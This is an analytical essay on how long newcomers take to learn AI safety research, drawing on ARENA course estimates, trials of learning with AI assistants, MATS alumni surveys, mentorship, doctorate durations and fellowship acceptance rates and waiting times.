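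The 26 people who finished ARENA's course in June 2026 estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn its four weeks of taught material without supervision. They put reinforcement learning at 3.3 weeks, neural network fundamentals at 2.6, transformers and interpretability at 2.4, and model evaluations at 1.3. At 30 to 35 hours a week, 9.6 weeks is roughly 290 to 340 hours.

The participants were guessing about something they hadn't tried. One of them thought the course helped mainly by providing the structure and motivation to study the material at all, rather than by teaching it much faster. The group that finished in February gave ARENA a similar total, 9.4 weeks, but put the fundamentals at 1.6 weeks and interpretability at 3.2. That group included more experienced software engineers, which may be why they expected the fundamentals to take less time.

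### Totals for two newcomers

These estimates give very different totals for two hypothetical newcomers, an experienced software engineer who knows little mathematics or machine learning and a mathematics student who can't yet program well.

The totals leave out reading about AI safety. The engineer skips level 2, and the student skips the mathematics in level 3, assumed to be half of that level. On the first two routes, the student first spends 100 to 200 hours learning to program, as in level 2. The engineer spends 50 to 100 hours on mathematics before ARENA, which requires some.

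| Route | What the newcomer can do at the end | Engineer's hours | Student's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's early guesses, then his practice projects | Run small interpretability experiments | 110–240 | 210–440 |
| ARENA and preparation | Complete a one-week project | 210–280 | 260–380 |
| Levels 2 to 7 of the 2022 guide | Publish original experiments | 500–1,000 | 550–1,100 |

At Bailey's pace of 20 hours a week, the engineer would need 6 to 50 weeks and the student 11 to 55. If each of the five papers in level 6 took 220 hours, the engineer's total on the longest route would rise to 1,500 to 1,900 hours.

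The routes differ in length mostly because they have different endpoints. After 240 hours, an engineer might be ready to test a small idea about a language model, but they wouldn't have reproduced five papers or published anything. At Bailey's pace, the MATS estimate of six months or more for an Iterator would be at least 520 hours, which is near the bottom of the range for the longest route.

The table understates the mathematics student's disadvantage. Level 2 is only the standard of an introductory university course, while the engineer has years of practice at writing and fixing large programs. To become an equally good engineer, the student would need far more than 200 hours of programming. For theoretical research, the engineer could easily be at a disadvantage instead.

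### Mathematics and other study that can wait

Newcomers can easily study too much mathematics. The resources for level 3 include courses in probability, linear algebra and multivariable calculus. A full university course often takes more than 100 hours, so all three could take over 300, well above the estimate for the whole level. The guide's author listed them for completeness and thinks many engineers need only the first few sections of each, because software now does the calculus for training a network. Bailey's experience with linear algebra supports this.

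Nanda and Smith wrote a guide to the prerequisites for mechanistic interpretability because they thought people "wildly overestimate" the core skills required. They still want newcomers to understand linear algebra deeply and intuitively. Interpretability researchers use it constantly because they treat the long lists of numbers that make up a model's internal activity as vectors.

The ARENA graduate also thinks people studying alone could skip parts of the bootcamp: a day of ray tracing (a graphics exercise for practicing with arrays of numbers) and the section on training a model across several processors. They could also use backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust a network, without implementing it themselves. But the graduate recommends doing almost all of the day on building transformers. This is the opinion of one person who already knew much of the theory.

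Newcomers can usually postpone mathematics without much harm, because they can return to it when a project requires it, and learning it too early can waste hundreds of hours. Theoretical researchers are an exception, since they need mathematics from the start. Postponing the basics of machine learning is riskier for anyone who wants to run experiments, as Richard Möhn concluded after trying to produce results without knowing those basics.

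### What coding agents can do for a newcomer

AI agents can now do much of the work newcomers used to practice on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running trained models.

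Newcomers may get less out of the same agents than OpenAI's researchers, who know how to describe a task precisely and can usually tell when a result is wrong. Newcomers can still save time on routine code. One reader of the ARENA graduate's guide suggested leaving plots and logging results to a language model. In the summer of 2026, working with coding agents was among the new topics that ARENA participants requested most often.

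Agents may also let people skip some training. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI allowed them to do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work they previously couldn't do, and 45% described doing familiar work faster. These results are self-reported, and many of these professional developers could probably check the AI's work better than a beginner.

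Level 6 is likely to change most. An agent can do much of the work of reproducing a simple paper, so a newcomer could reproduce five far sooner than in 2022. But a finished reproduction is now weaker evidence that the newcomer understands the method or could find a mistake in it.

### A trial of learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers who use AI learn less from their work. Shen did the research as an Anthropic fellow. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once.

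The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The assistant could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's main concepts, reading code and finding errors.

The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if AI made no difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

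How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Anthropic describes 12 who mostly relied on it to write or fix their code and averaged about 33%. Another 12, who asked for explanations or only asked about concepts, averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the second 12 may have been more capable or more interested in learning.

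The trial is good evidence that people can complete a task with AI and learn little from it, but much weaker evidence about what happens over months of study. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, the engineers were told to work as fast as possible, and they used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Goedecke, a software engineer, agrees with another critic that participants had no incentive to take the time to learn Trio. A newcomer who expects to use PyTorch for years has a much better reason to learn it properly.

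Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it. The harm was greatest among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

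In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Some of that gap could have existed beforehand if people who struggled were more likely to ask for help. But the AI users did better with AI than they did afterwards without it, so newcomers who judge their progress by what they produce with an agent may overestimate how much they have learned.

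Nanda suggests a way of using AI that resembles the better-scoring approaches. A newcomer writes an explanation of a technique, gives it to a language model along with a relevant paper, and asks what the explanation gets wrong. Model feedback tends to be flattering, so he advises telling the model that somebody else wrote the explanation.

No one yet knows whether newcomers who learn with agents become competent sooner. None of these experiments followed people from their first lessons to a research job, and the estimates for the seven levels date from before ChatGPT. ARENA's surveys don't clearly show that studying alone has become quicker. Over the last three courses with published results, participants' estimates for the interpretability material fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4, but the estimate for the whole course rose slightly between the last two.

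It is also unclear which skills newcomers will still need. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, less time than many newcomers would need to complete the full set of levels. As long as agents fail often, somebody has to notice their errors, and learning with AI hurt this skill most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

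## How much time depends on mentors and feedback

A newcomer's errors are easier to catch when an experienced mentor also looks at the work, usually in regular meetings during a fellowship, a job or a doctorate. Nobody seems to have compared how long newcomers take with and without a mentor, so the evidence is mostly advice and surveys about what people found useful.

### What a mentor supplies

A mentor often begins by supplying a research question. The question should be unanswered, worth answering, and answerable in the time available, which beginners find hard to judge. One reader of *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* asked Neel Nanda how to tell, before running any experiments, whether answering a question would reveal something new or only confirm something obvious. Nanda replied that this was a matter of research taste, which would improve with time.

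Taking a research question from a mentor saves a newcomer time immediately, but it doesn't teach them to choose the next one. That drawback matters less for someone who wants to be a research contributor than for someone who wants to lead. The arrangement can also fail, as it did when Jay Bailey arrived at MATS and his mentor's projects weren't ready.

Mentors also correct mistakes early. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is happening and what their plan is. A newcomer can't easily tell this ordinary confusion from a dead end, but a mentor who has seen a similar experiment fail may recognize the dead end within a week. Nanda also warns that novices often become confident in a research direction before they have learned to doubt bad ones.

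A simple model separates the value of choosing better questions from the value of being corrected early. Suppose a share *p* of a newcomer's projects is worth continuing, and she needs *w* weeks to recognize one that isn't. On average, she starts (1 − *p*)/*p* bad projects before her first good one and loses *w*(1 − *p*)/*p* weeks on them. The table uses invented values for *p* and *w*.

| Projects worth continuing | Weeks lost if she needs four weeks to recognize a bad one | Weeks lost if she needs one week |
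|---|---|---|
| One in four | 12 | 3 |
| One in two | 4 | 1 |

With these numbers, early correction saves slightly more time than better questions do, and a mentor who provides both saves 11 weeks. The model overstates how long it takes to learn alone, because it assumes people learn nothing from bad projects. Nanda thinks it is often a good learning experience to pursue an exciting idea once or twice and find out it was wrong.

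Much of what a mentor knows about the field is not written down. One alumnus told MATS that the best part of the program was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". A world-model here is roughly a picture of how the parts of a subject fit together and which claims to trust. The alumnus came to understand transformers through conversations with these researchers.

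A mentor can help a newcomer skip some of the literature. For example, a mentor can say in a sentence that later work overturned a result, which might otherwise take the newcomer hours to find out. But the newcomer still has to do the learning, as Gretta Duleba does after John Wentworth's explanations.

A mentor probably helps most with research taste, because feedback on it is otherwise slow. A newcomer can bring ten ideas to a meeting, guess which ones the mentor will like, and find out that afternoon. Testing the same ten ideas in two-week sprints would take 20 weeks. Nanda says people learn taste much faster with a mentor. But the mentor is only predicting which ideas will work, and a newcomer who copies the mentor's taste will also copy their blind spots.

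Finally, a mentor can write a reference. This doesn't help the newcomer learn faster, but it may shorten the gap between being able to do a job and getting one. The other kinds of help can speed up both learning and hiring, since a newcomer who learns faster will also have better work to show an employer.

### What MATS alumni thought had helped

In its 2024 survey of 72 alumni, MATS asked how much value they had got from each part of the program. Of these alumni, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, and 82% said the same about their peers.

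Peers didn't necessarily matter more than mentors. The figures combine two answers, so they don't show how many people put either one first, and the gap between them is about seven people. Everyone surveyed also had a mentor. Fellows who already have a good question and someone to correct them may benefit a lot from talking to each other, but a group of beginners on their own might not do as well.

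MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring. The most valuable had more time and experience, and they included several safety researchers at companies that build the most advanced AI models. A famous researcher who is too busy to meet may therefore save a newcomer little time. Senior supervisors are scarce, so programs can't easily grow without giving fellows busier or less experienced mentors.

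Some MATS alumni got help for much longer than the program lasted, so the length of a fellowship can greatly understate how long someone had a mentor. One had been "in continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years. Another still asked people from MATS for help in their daily research. Through the program, 54% of respondents had met a mentor or adviser and 63% had met a research collaborator, while 15% reported no useful connections of the kinds MATS asked about.

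Other alumni credited things that had little to do with mentoring. One valued concentrating on work for two months without having to think about food or logistics. Another said their picture of the field came "by osmosis" from seminars, peers, other people's mentors and conversations at parties, and couldn't attribute it to anyone in particular.

The program also took time away from other learning. One alumnus said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of research time. Another had left a job as a machine learning engineer and thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying, because the technical problems at that job were harder.

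Fifty-four percent of respondents, or about 39 people, had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. MATS asked how the program had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (49%), followed by "legible career capital" (38%), meaning evidence of ability that an employer can easily recognize. Only 8% said the program had contributed nothing.

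A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, asked alumni how the program had made a difference.

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

These counts come from the same unsigned analysis whose employment figures are inconsistent. Its summary also wrongly ranks connections and résumés above skills, which have the highest count. The share of respondents who credited skills is 26% if the counts cover all 123 respondents, or 30% if they cover only 106.

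If the counts are right, much of the benefit came from convincing employers. Résumés and references together received 51 mentions, compared with 32 for skills. But the total of 126 exceeds the number of respondents, so some people must have given several answers, and the 51 mentions may have come from as few as 30 people. It is also hard for alumni to separate convincing employers from gaining skills, because a mentor who writes a strong reference has usually watched the fellow become good at something.

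### A survey in Australia and New Zealand

In 2024, an organizer who supports people entering AI safety in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 of them for about an hour each. The organizer listed 15 barriers from the interviews, then asked 37 people how much each had held them back, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Seventeen respondents worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Twenty-one did or wanted technical work, 13 preferred governance and policy, and three wanted to help build the field.

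| Barrier | Technical | Governance and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of mentorship | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Lack of local, well-paid jobs | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Confusion about how much upskilling they needed | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Lack of good feedback on their work | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Difficulty making and following a career plan | 2.50 | 2.69 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.10 | 1.69 |
| Lack of money | 1.90 | 2.92 |

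Technical people rated lack of mentorship as their biggest barrier, with an average of 3.3, between "moderately" and "very". The two groups differed most on feedback, which fits the idea that people learning to do technical research depend heavily on having their work checked.

The order of the top two barriers could easily be due to chance. Only half a point separates mentorship from jobs. The organizer didn't publish how much the answers varied, but if the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, the standard error of an average over 21 people would be about a third of a point. The two questions also weren't quite parallel, because the one about jobs was limited to local jobs. Mentors may also be harder to find in Australia and New Zealand than in Berkeley or London, where the largest fellowships are.

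Three of the barriers in the table concern guidance: mentorship, feedback, and confusion about upskilling. A mentor could help with all three, so someone without a mentor may have reported the same problem three times. The scores measure how hindered people felt, so a score of 3.3 can't be converted into months.

None of the 15 barriers concerned reading, so the survey can't show whether newcomers lose more time to the literature or to the lack of a mentor. *Please help me find research on aspiring AI safety folk* describes interviews, apparently by the same organizer, in which some technical people said they had felt "overwhelmed by the vast amount of material to learn" and others had seen no clear way to navigate it. The interviewees also complained that once they had started, they couldn't tell whether they were doing well or learning fast enough, which a mentor could often tell them in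 one conversation.

### Whether a newcomer needs a mentor

Richard Ngo wrote in 2023 that "alignment is mentorship-constrained". In *AGI safety career advice*, he tells people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, for example in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. Nanda calls a good mentor "a major accelerator" and advises newcomers to look hard for one.

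An unsigned guide for newcomers recommends finding a mentor if possible, but not letting the lack of one stop you. According to the guide, people can get almost everything a mentor offers by doing research, talking to peers and asking them for feedback, though they will take a bit longer and run into a few more dead ends.

These positions are closer than they sound. Ngo accepts that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and he encourages those who are excited to try it to do so if they choose research with fast feedback. The main disagreement is about how much longer it takes to learn without a mentor, and neither side offers measurements.

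How much time a mentor saves probably depends on how quickly the work itself exposes mistakes. Nanda's short sprints limit how long a bad project can last, and he also advises newcomers to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. In the model above, a newcomer with neither a mentor nor a time limit loses 12 weeks to bad projects before finding a good one. Stopping each bad project after two weeks reduces the loss to 6 weeks, and having a mentor reduces it to 1, so the time limit saves more than half as much time as a mentor.

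A rule of dropping every idea after two weeks works less well in theoretical research, where it could mean abandoning good ideas along with bad ones. But if each bad idea takes three months to fail, three of them take nine months. A mentor should therefore save more time for theorists than for experimenters. Alex Altair had no mentor to cut short his theory project, which grew from four weeks to most of a year.

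Peers can find a bug, point out a confusing paragraph or encourage someone to keep going. Encouragement can matter because the work can be lonely. Of the 36 people in Australia and New Zealand who answered a question about loneliness, 14 had often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, and one MATS alumnus called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". But a group of beginners can easily choose a question that has already been answered, and their references for each other don't carry much weight.

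AI models can now provide some of the correction a mentor would, at any hour. Nanda wrote in September 2025 that models struggled to beat experts but often beat novices, and he expected this part of his guide to go out of date quickly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a newcomer without a mentor probably loses less time to ordinary technical mistakes today than in 2023. It's less clear how well AI can replace a mentor's judgment about which questions are worth asking. Some employers will also still want a reference from a colleague they trust.

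Mentors don't have to be alignment researchers. Ngo thought that most of the best researchers and mentors were not yet working on alignment, so a newcomer might do better with someone outside the field, provided that person is keen to supervise work relevant to alignment. The unsigned guide suggests asking people nearby who can teach general research skills, because leading alignment researchers already get many requests. One career adviser thought the shortage of mentors was much less severe for people who enter through academia or software engineering than for those who rely on fellowships.

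A mentor from outside alignment can teach someone to design experiments and interpret results, but usually can't say which alignment agendas have already failed. A newcomer could learn about those failures from alignment researchers in far fewer hours than it takes to learn research as a whole. Richard Möhn, for example, lacked basics of machine learning that many people outside alignment could have taught him.

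Even a very useful mentor may not be worth waiting for. In the model, a mentor saves a newcomer 11 weeks on the way to her first good project, so doing nothing for four months until a fellowship began would lose her more time than the mentor saved at that stage. If she ran small projects in the meantime, she would lose much less time and might have better questions for the mentor.

### How this compares with a doctorate

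A doctorate is the traditional way to learn research under a supervisor. People who earned computer science doctorates in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program, 6.8 from the start of graduate school and 8.0 from the bachelor's degree, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). These times seem stable. Among men, the median from the start of the program was 5.7 years in NCSES's figures for both 2024 and 2023, and 5.8 in those for 2022.

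The main phase of a MATS fellowship lasts about three months, and even with a year's extension the program takes less than a quarter of the 5.7 years. If people need that long under a supervisor to become researchers, a fellowship can supply only a small part of the training. The 5.7 years also fits the estimate by Gleave and colleagues that a research lead needs around five years, which is unsurprising because they were recommending a doctorate.

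But students may be competent to work independently well before they graduate, and then spend another year or two finishing a thesis. Many also take courses and teach. Bowman, Eden and Myers (2026) argue in *The 4-Year Ph.D. Is a Design Choice* that students finish on time in programs that plan for it from admission onwards. If they are right, part of the 5.7 years to a degree reflects how universities organize it rather than how long people need to learn research.

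Training time also depends on the field. In biology or astrophysics, it can take a six-year doctorate to get publishable results, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, while experiments in AI are quick. Someone who can run and discuss an experiment every few days gets more practice per year than someone who waits months for data. The computer science median is less affected by slow experiments, but it covers every branch of the field and includes people with no interest in alignment.

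The figure also has survivorship bias, because NCSES surveys only people who completed a doctorate. Those who left after three years don't count towards the median. The doctoral data do cover nearly everyone who graduated.

It may be fairer to compare doctorates and fellowships by hours of supervision than by years. A doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week, 48 weeks a year, would get about 270 hours over 5.7 years. At the same rate, a fellow would get 12 hours in a 12-week fellowship, or about 60 with a year's extension. Actual meetings vary widely, but a fellowship would need far more intensive mentoring to provide as much supervision as a doctorate.

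Some fellows have already had that supervision elsewhere. Of the alumni who answered the 2024 MATS survey, 20% had a doctorate and another 40% a master's degree. Someone who has spent years learning to do research in physics may need only a few months with a mentor to apply those skills to alignment. A recent graduate with a bachelor's degree has to learn the skills first, and 12 hours of meetings won't help much with that.

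## Time spent waiting for places, funding and jobs

The time until a first job tends to overstate how long newcomers needed to become competent, because someone who is already competent still has to apply, wait for an answer and often wait again for a start date.

Mentors at MATS seem to have noticed that competent fellows can't always get hired. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked them what their fellows could achieve within a year. They thought 77% of the fellows they evaluated could get a paper into a top conference, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. So they thought at least 36% could publish at that level but not get an offer. Some of those fellows may have lacked skills that employers want and conferences don't test, so a shortage of jobs may not explain the whole difference.

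### Applications take hours, but the waiting takes months

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) lists the hours one applicant spent applying to seven programs. The MATS application took 22 hours, 13 of them on questions set by individual mentors. Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, took about 15, not counting a coding test whose score carried over from MATS. SPAR took 9, and the other four took 3 to 4 each. The total was about 60 hours, or three weeks at Jay Bailey's pace of 20 hours a week.

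Some of those hours were useful practice. For Astra, the applicant had five hours to form hypotheses on a given topic, run experiments and prepare a presentation. *Honest take on AI safety programs* describes another newcomer, rejected by almost every program, who developed a SPAR mentor's test task into a conference workshop paper. But applications can also take time away from learning. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months of prioritizing applications, which its author came to see as practice at signaling competence rather than gaining it.

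Fixed deadlines and start dates add much more calendar time than filling in application forms. MATS closed applications on September 6, 2026 for a program that starts on January 19, 2027, so successful applicants wait more than four months. Anthropic's deadline for its January fellowship was October 18. LASR Labs began one program on July 20, 2026 and will begin the next on January 11, 2027, so someone who just missed the first waits almost six months for the second. People can study or earn money in the meantime, but those who need no more study wait just as long.

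The applicant who tried seven programs got offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, and believed that ERA accepted about 1% of applicants. MATS and MARS rejected the same person, although MATS was less selective than ERA by the applicant's figures. SPAR also rejected the applicant at first, but reversed its decision after two mentors got in touch. If the applicant had tried only MATS and MARS, they would have had to wait for another round despite having the same skills.

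### Acceptance rates

MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the unofficial, unsigned analysis that also covers MATS alumni, counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for the summer 2026 program. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues write in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (2026) that Pivotal, a nine-week program in London, typically accepts around 3% of applicants, and that similar programs accept 1–5%. SPAR gives higher acceptance rates in *Advice for applying*.

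*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, reports that Anthropic's fellowship had 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications. Anthropic's page for the fellowship doesn't give an acceptance rate.

| Program | Round | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autumn 2025 | At most 1.6% |
| Pivotal | Typical | About 3% |
| MATS | Typical | About 4–7% |
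| MATS | Summer 2026 | 5.7% |
| SPAR, 1–2 projects | Autumn 2025 | 13% |
| SPAR, 3–5 projects | Autumn 2025 | 20% |
| SPAR, 6–10 projects | Autumn 2025 | 33% |

The SPAR rates measure how often people get into at least one project, so each extra application gives an applicant another chance. People who apply to ten projects may also be keener or better prepared than people who apply to one.

Programs now receive far more applications, but they have also added places. MATS received 878 completed applications for its seventh program and 2,210 for its tenth, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, from the same unsigned analysis. In a discussion of *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a Pivotal staff member guessed that acceptance rates had stayed roughly constant over about two years because programs had added places as interest grew. Pivotal grew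 from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

### How long someone might wait

Suppose a program takes applications every six months, and a newcomer who is already good enough for it has a 20% chance of getting in each time. On average she will need 1/0.2 = 5 applications. She makes the first immediately, so the expected wait is four gaps of six months, or two years. With a 10% chance, she would need 10 applications and wait four and a half years on average.

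If rounds are six months apart and *p* is the chance of acceptance in each, the expected wait is 6(1/*p* − 1) months. Halving *p* more than doubles the expected wait.

| Chance per round | Average number of applications | Average wait | Still without a place after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 9 months | 8% |
| 20% | 5 | 24 months | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 54 months | 59% |
| 5% | 20 | 114 months | 77% |

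These waits run from the first application to the successful one and don't include the months until the program starts. The newcomer in this example was already good enough when she first applied, and she learns nothing while she waits. In a survey, the whole wait would still look like time she needed to qualify.

Applicants' chances vary widely, so the 5% row doesn't describe a typical applicant to a program that accepts 5%. If 10 of 100 applicants each had a 40% chance and the other 90 each had a 1% chance, the program would accept about five people. The strong applicants would wait nine months on average. The others would wait almost 50 years, so nearly all of them would give up. One reader of Pivotal's post expected this kind of skew, with a few applicants having a very good chance and most having almost none.

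An applicant's chances can also change between rounds. About a quarter of the applicants for MATS's summer 2026 program had applied before. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of them as people they would like to take, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The difference was still large among applicants who reached the final stage for experimental research, at 25.9% against 14.6%, though the analysis plays it down. The returning applicants may have learned a lot since their last attempt, in which case the months between rounds weren't wasted. But they may also have become better at filling in the form, and weaker applicants may not have tried again.

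Applying to several programs shortens the wait. If three programs each had a 20% chance of accepting the newcomer, and decided independently, the newcomer would have a 49% chance of at least one offer per round and an expected wait of about six months. The actual wait would be longer, because programs look for many of the same things, so their decisions aren't independent.

### Why some people do a second fellowship

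Getting a place doesn't always end the wait for a job. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analyst manually reviewed the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships. The analyst thought these fellowships, which include MATS, ERA and Pivotal, could lead directly to a job. Some of them, such as GovAI, mainly train people for AI governance.

Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 after, so 13 must have done both. The analyst thought it inefficient that more than 10% went on to another fellowship after a program meant to be a last step.

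People who did a second fellowship may have needed more training. One reader compared a fellowship to a grant with mentoring attached, and thought it reasonable that some people need about three months and others about six. Or they may have been ready for a job but unable to find one, and the second fellowship gave them useful work, and often an income, while they kept looking. The profiles list the programs people attended but not the jobs they failed to get, so we can't tell from them how common each reason was.

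The order in which people did the programs is weak evidence about why they did more than one. Among ERA fellows, 9.5% had done another fellowship before and 20.2% did one after, while at MATS 15.1% had done one before and 6.9% did one after. This fits people moving from an easier program to a more demanding one because they were still learning, but it also fits people who already had the skills and wanted a better-known name on their résumé. The simplest way to find out would be to ask the 72 whether they had applied for jobs first.

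The 11.1% figure for people who did a later fellowship is probably too low, because current participants hadn't had time to start another. Still, most people in the data did only one of these programs, so repeated fellowships can't explain how long their route took. The data doesn't include people who never got into any of the nine programs.

Some fellows may have been competent before their first fellowship, if competence is measured by a first publication. The 2026 guide says, on anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to a full-time program already has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or something equivalent. The guide estimates, without giving data, that the whole move into AI safety takes several months in the optimistic case and a year or more in the median case.

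### What experienced professionals say delayed them

In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and to seven organization leaders and talent practitioners. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in fields including technology, law, government and healthcare. Thirteen people called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

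The clearest figure comes from one candidate, who spent eight months in an eight-stage hiring process for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. Most of the professionals reported spending hundreds of hours on the transition, but this covers courses, conferences and mentoring as well as applications, so it doesn't show how much of that time they spent learning.

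Seven interviewees thought employers were too cautious. Some employers would apparently rather leave a job unfilled for months than risk a bad hire. Others had trouble judging experience from outside the field. Seven interviewees also wanted better feedback, because candidates often couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had explained themselves badly or had applied at the wrong time. A newcomer who guesses wrong could spend months studying something they already know well enough.

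Employers also have trouble hiring. One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects job. Recruiters described résumés tailored so closely to the job that they couldn't be genuine, and one organization found that candidates with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. Some of the people waiting were therefore probably not ready for the jobs they wanted.

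Money affects how long people can keep trying. Three professionals said they could afford the move but knew others who couldn't. Three had obtained a transition grant or a paid fellowship, and one person who had switched found the grants hard to understand from outside. If newcomers run out of savings and take an unrelated job, learning the same things takes them more months. Seven of the professionals had reached a point where continuing felt unsustainable.

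The interviews are better evidence about the kinds of delay than about how common they are. Most of the professionals came forward after the same interviewers published an article about hiring problems, which would have attracted people who had experienced such problems. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. Many of the difficulties they describe concern management, operations and communications, so researchers may face shorter or longer delays.

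### Jobs that come before independence

Counting only the time until a first job can also underestimate how long people take to become competent, because some employers hire people who can't yet work independently and expect them to learn on the job. Employers can do this with Iterators because they can be useful before they have finished learning.

Anthropic's fellowship may lead to some early hires of this kind. Anthropic doesn't require its fellows to have a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers, and its mentors propose the projects. A physicist who had never trained a model before the fellowship would probably still need supervision after joining the company, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the fellows it later hired started with so little experience.

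People can be hired after they qualify for a job but before they can work independently, so a hiring date doesn't show how long either took. The hypothetical newcomer who began by reading in the evenings was hired two years before she became independent. If she could already do the job when her fellowship ended, she was also hired three months after she qualified for it.
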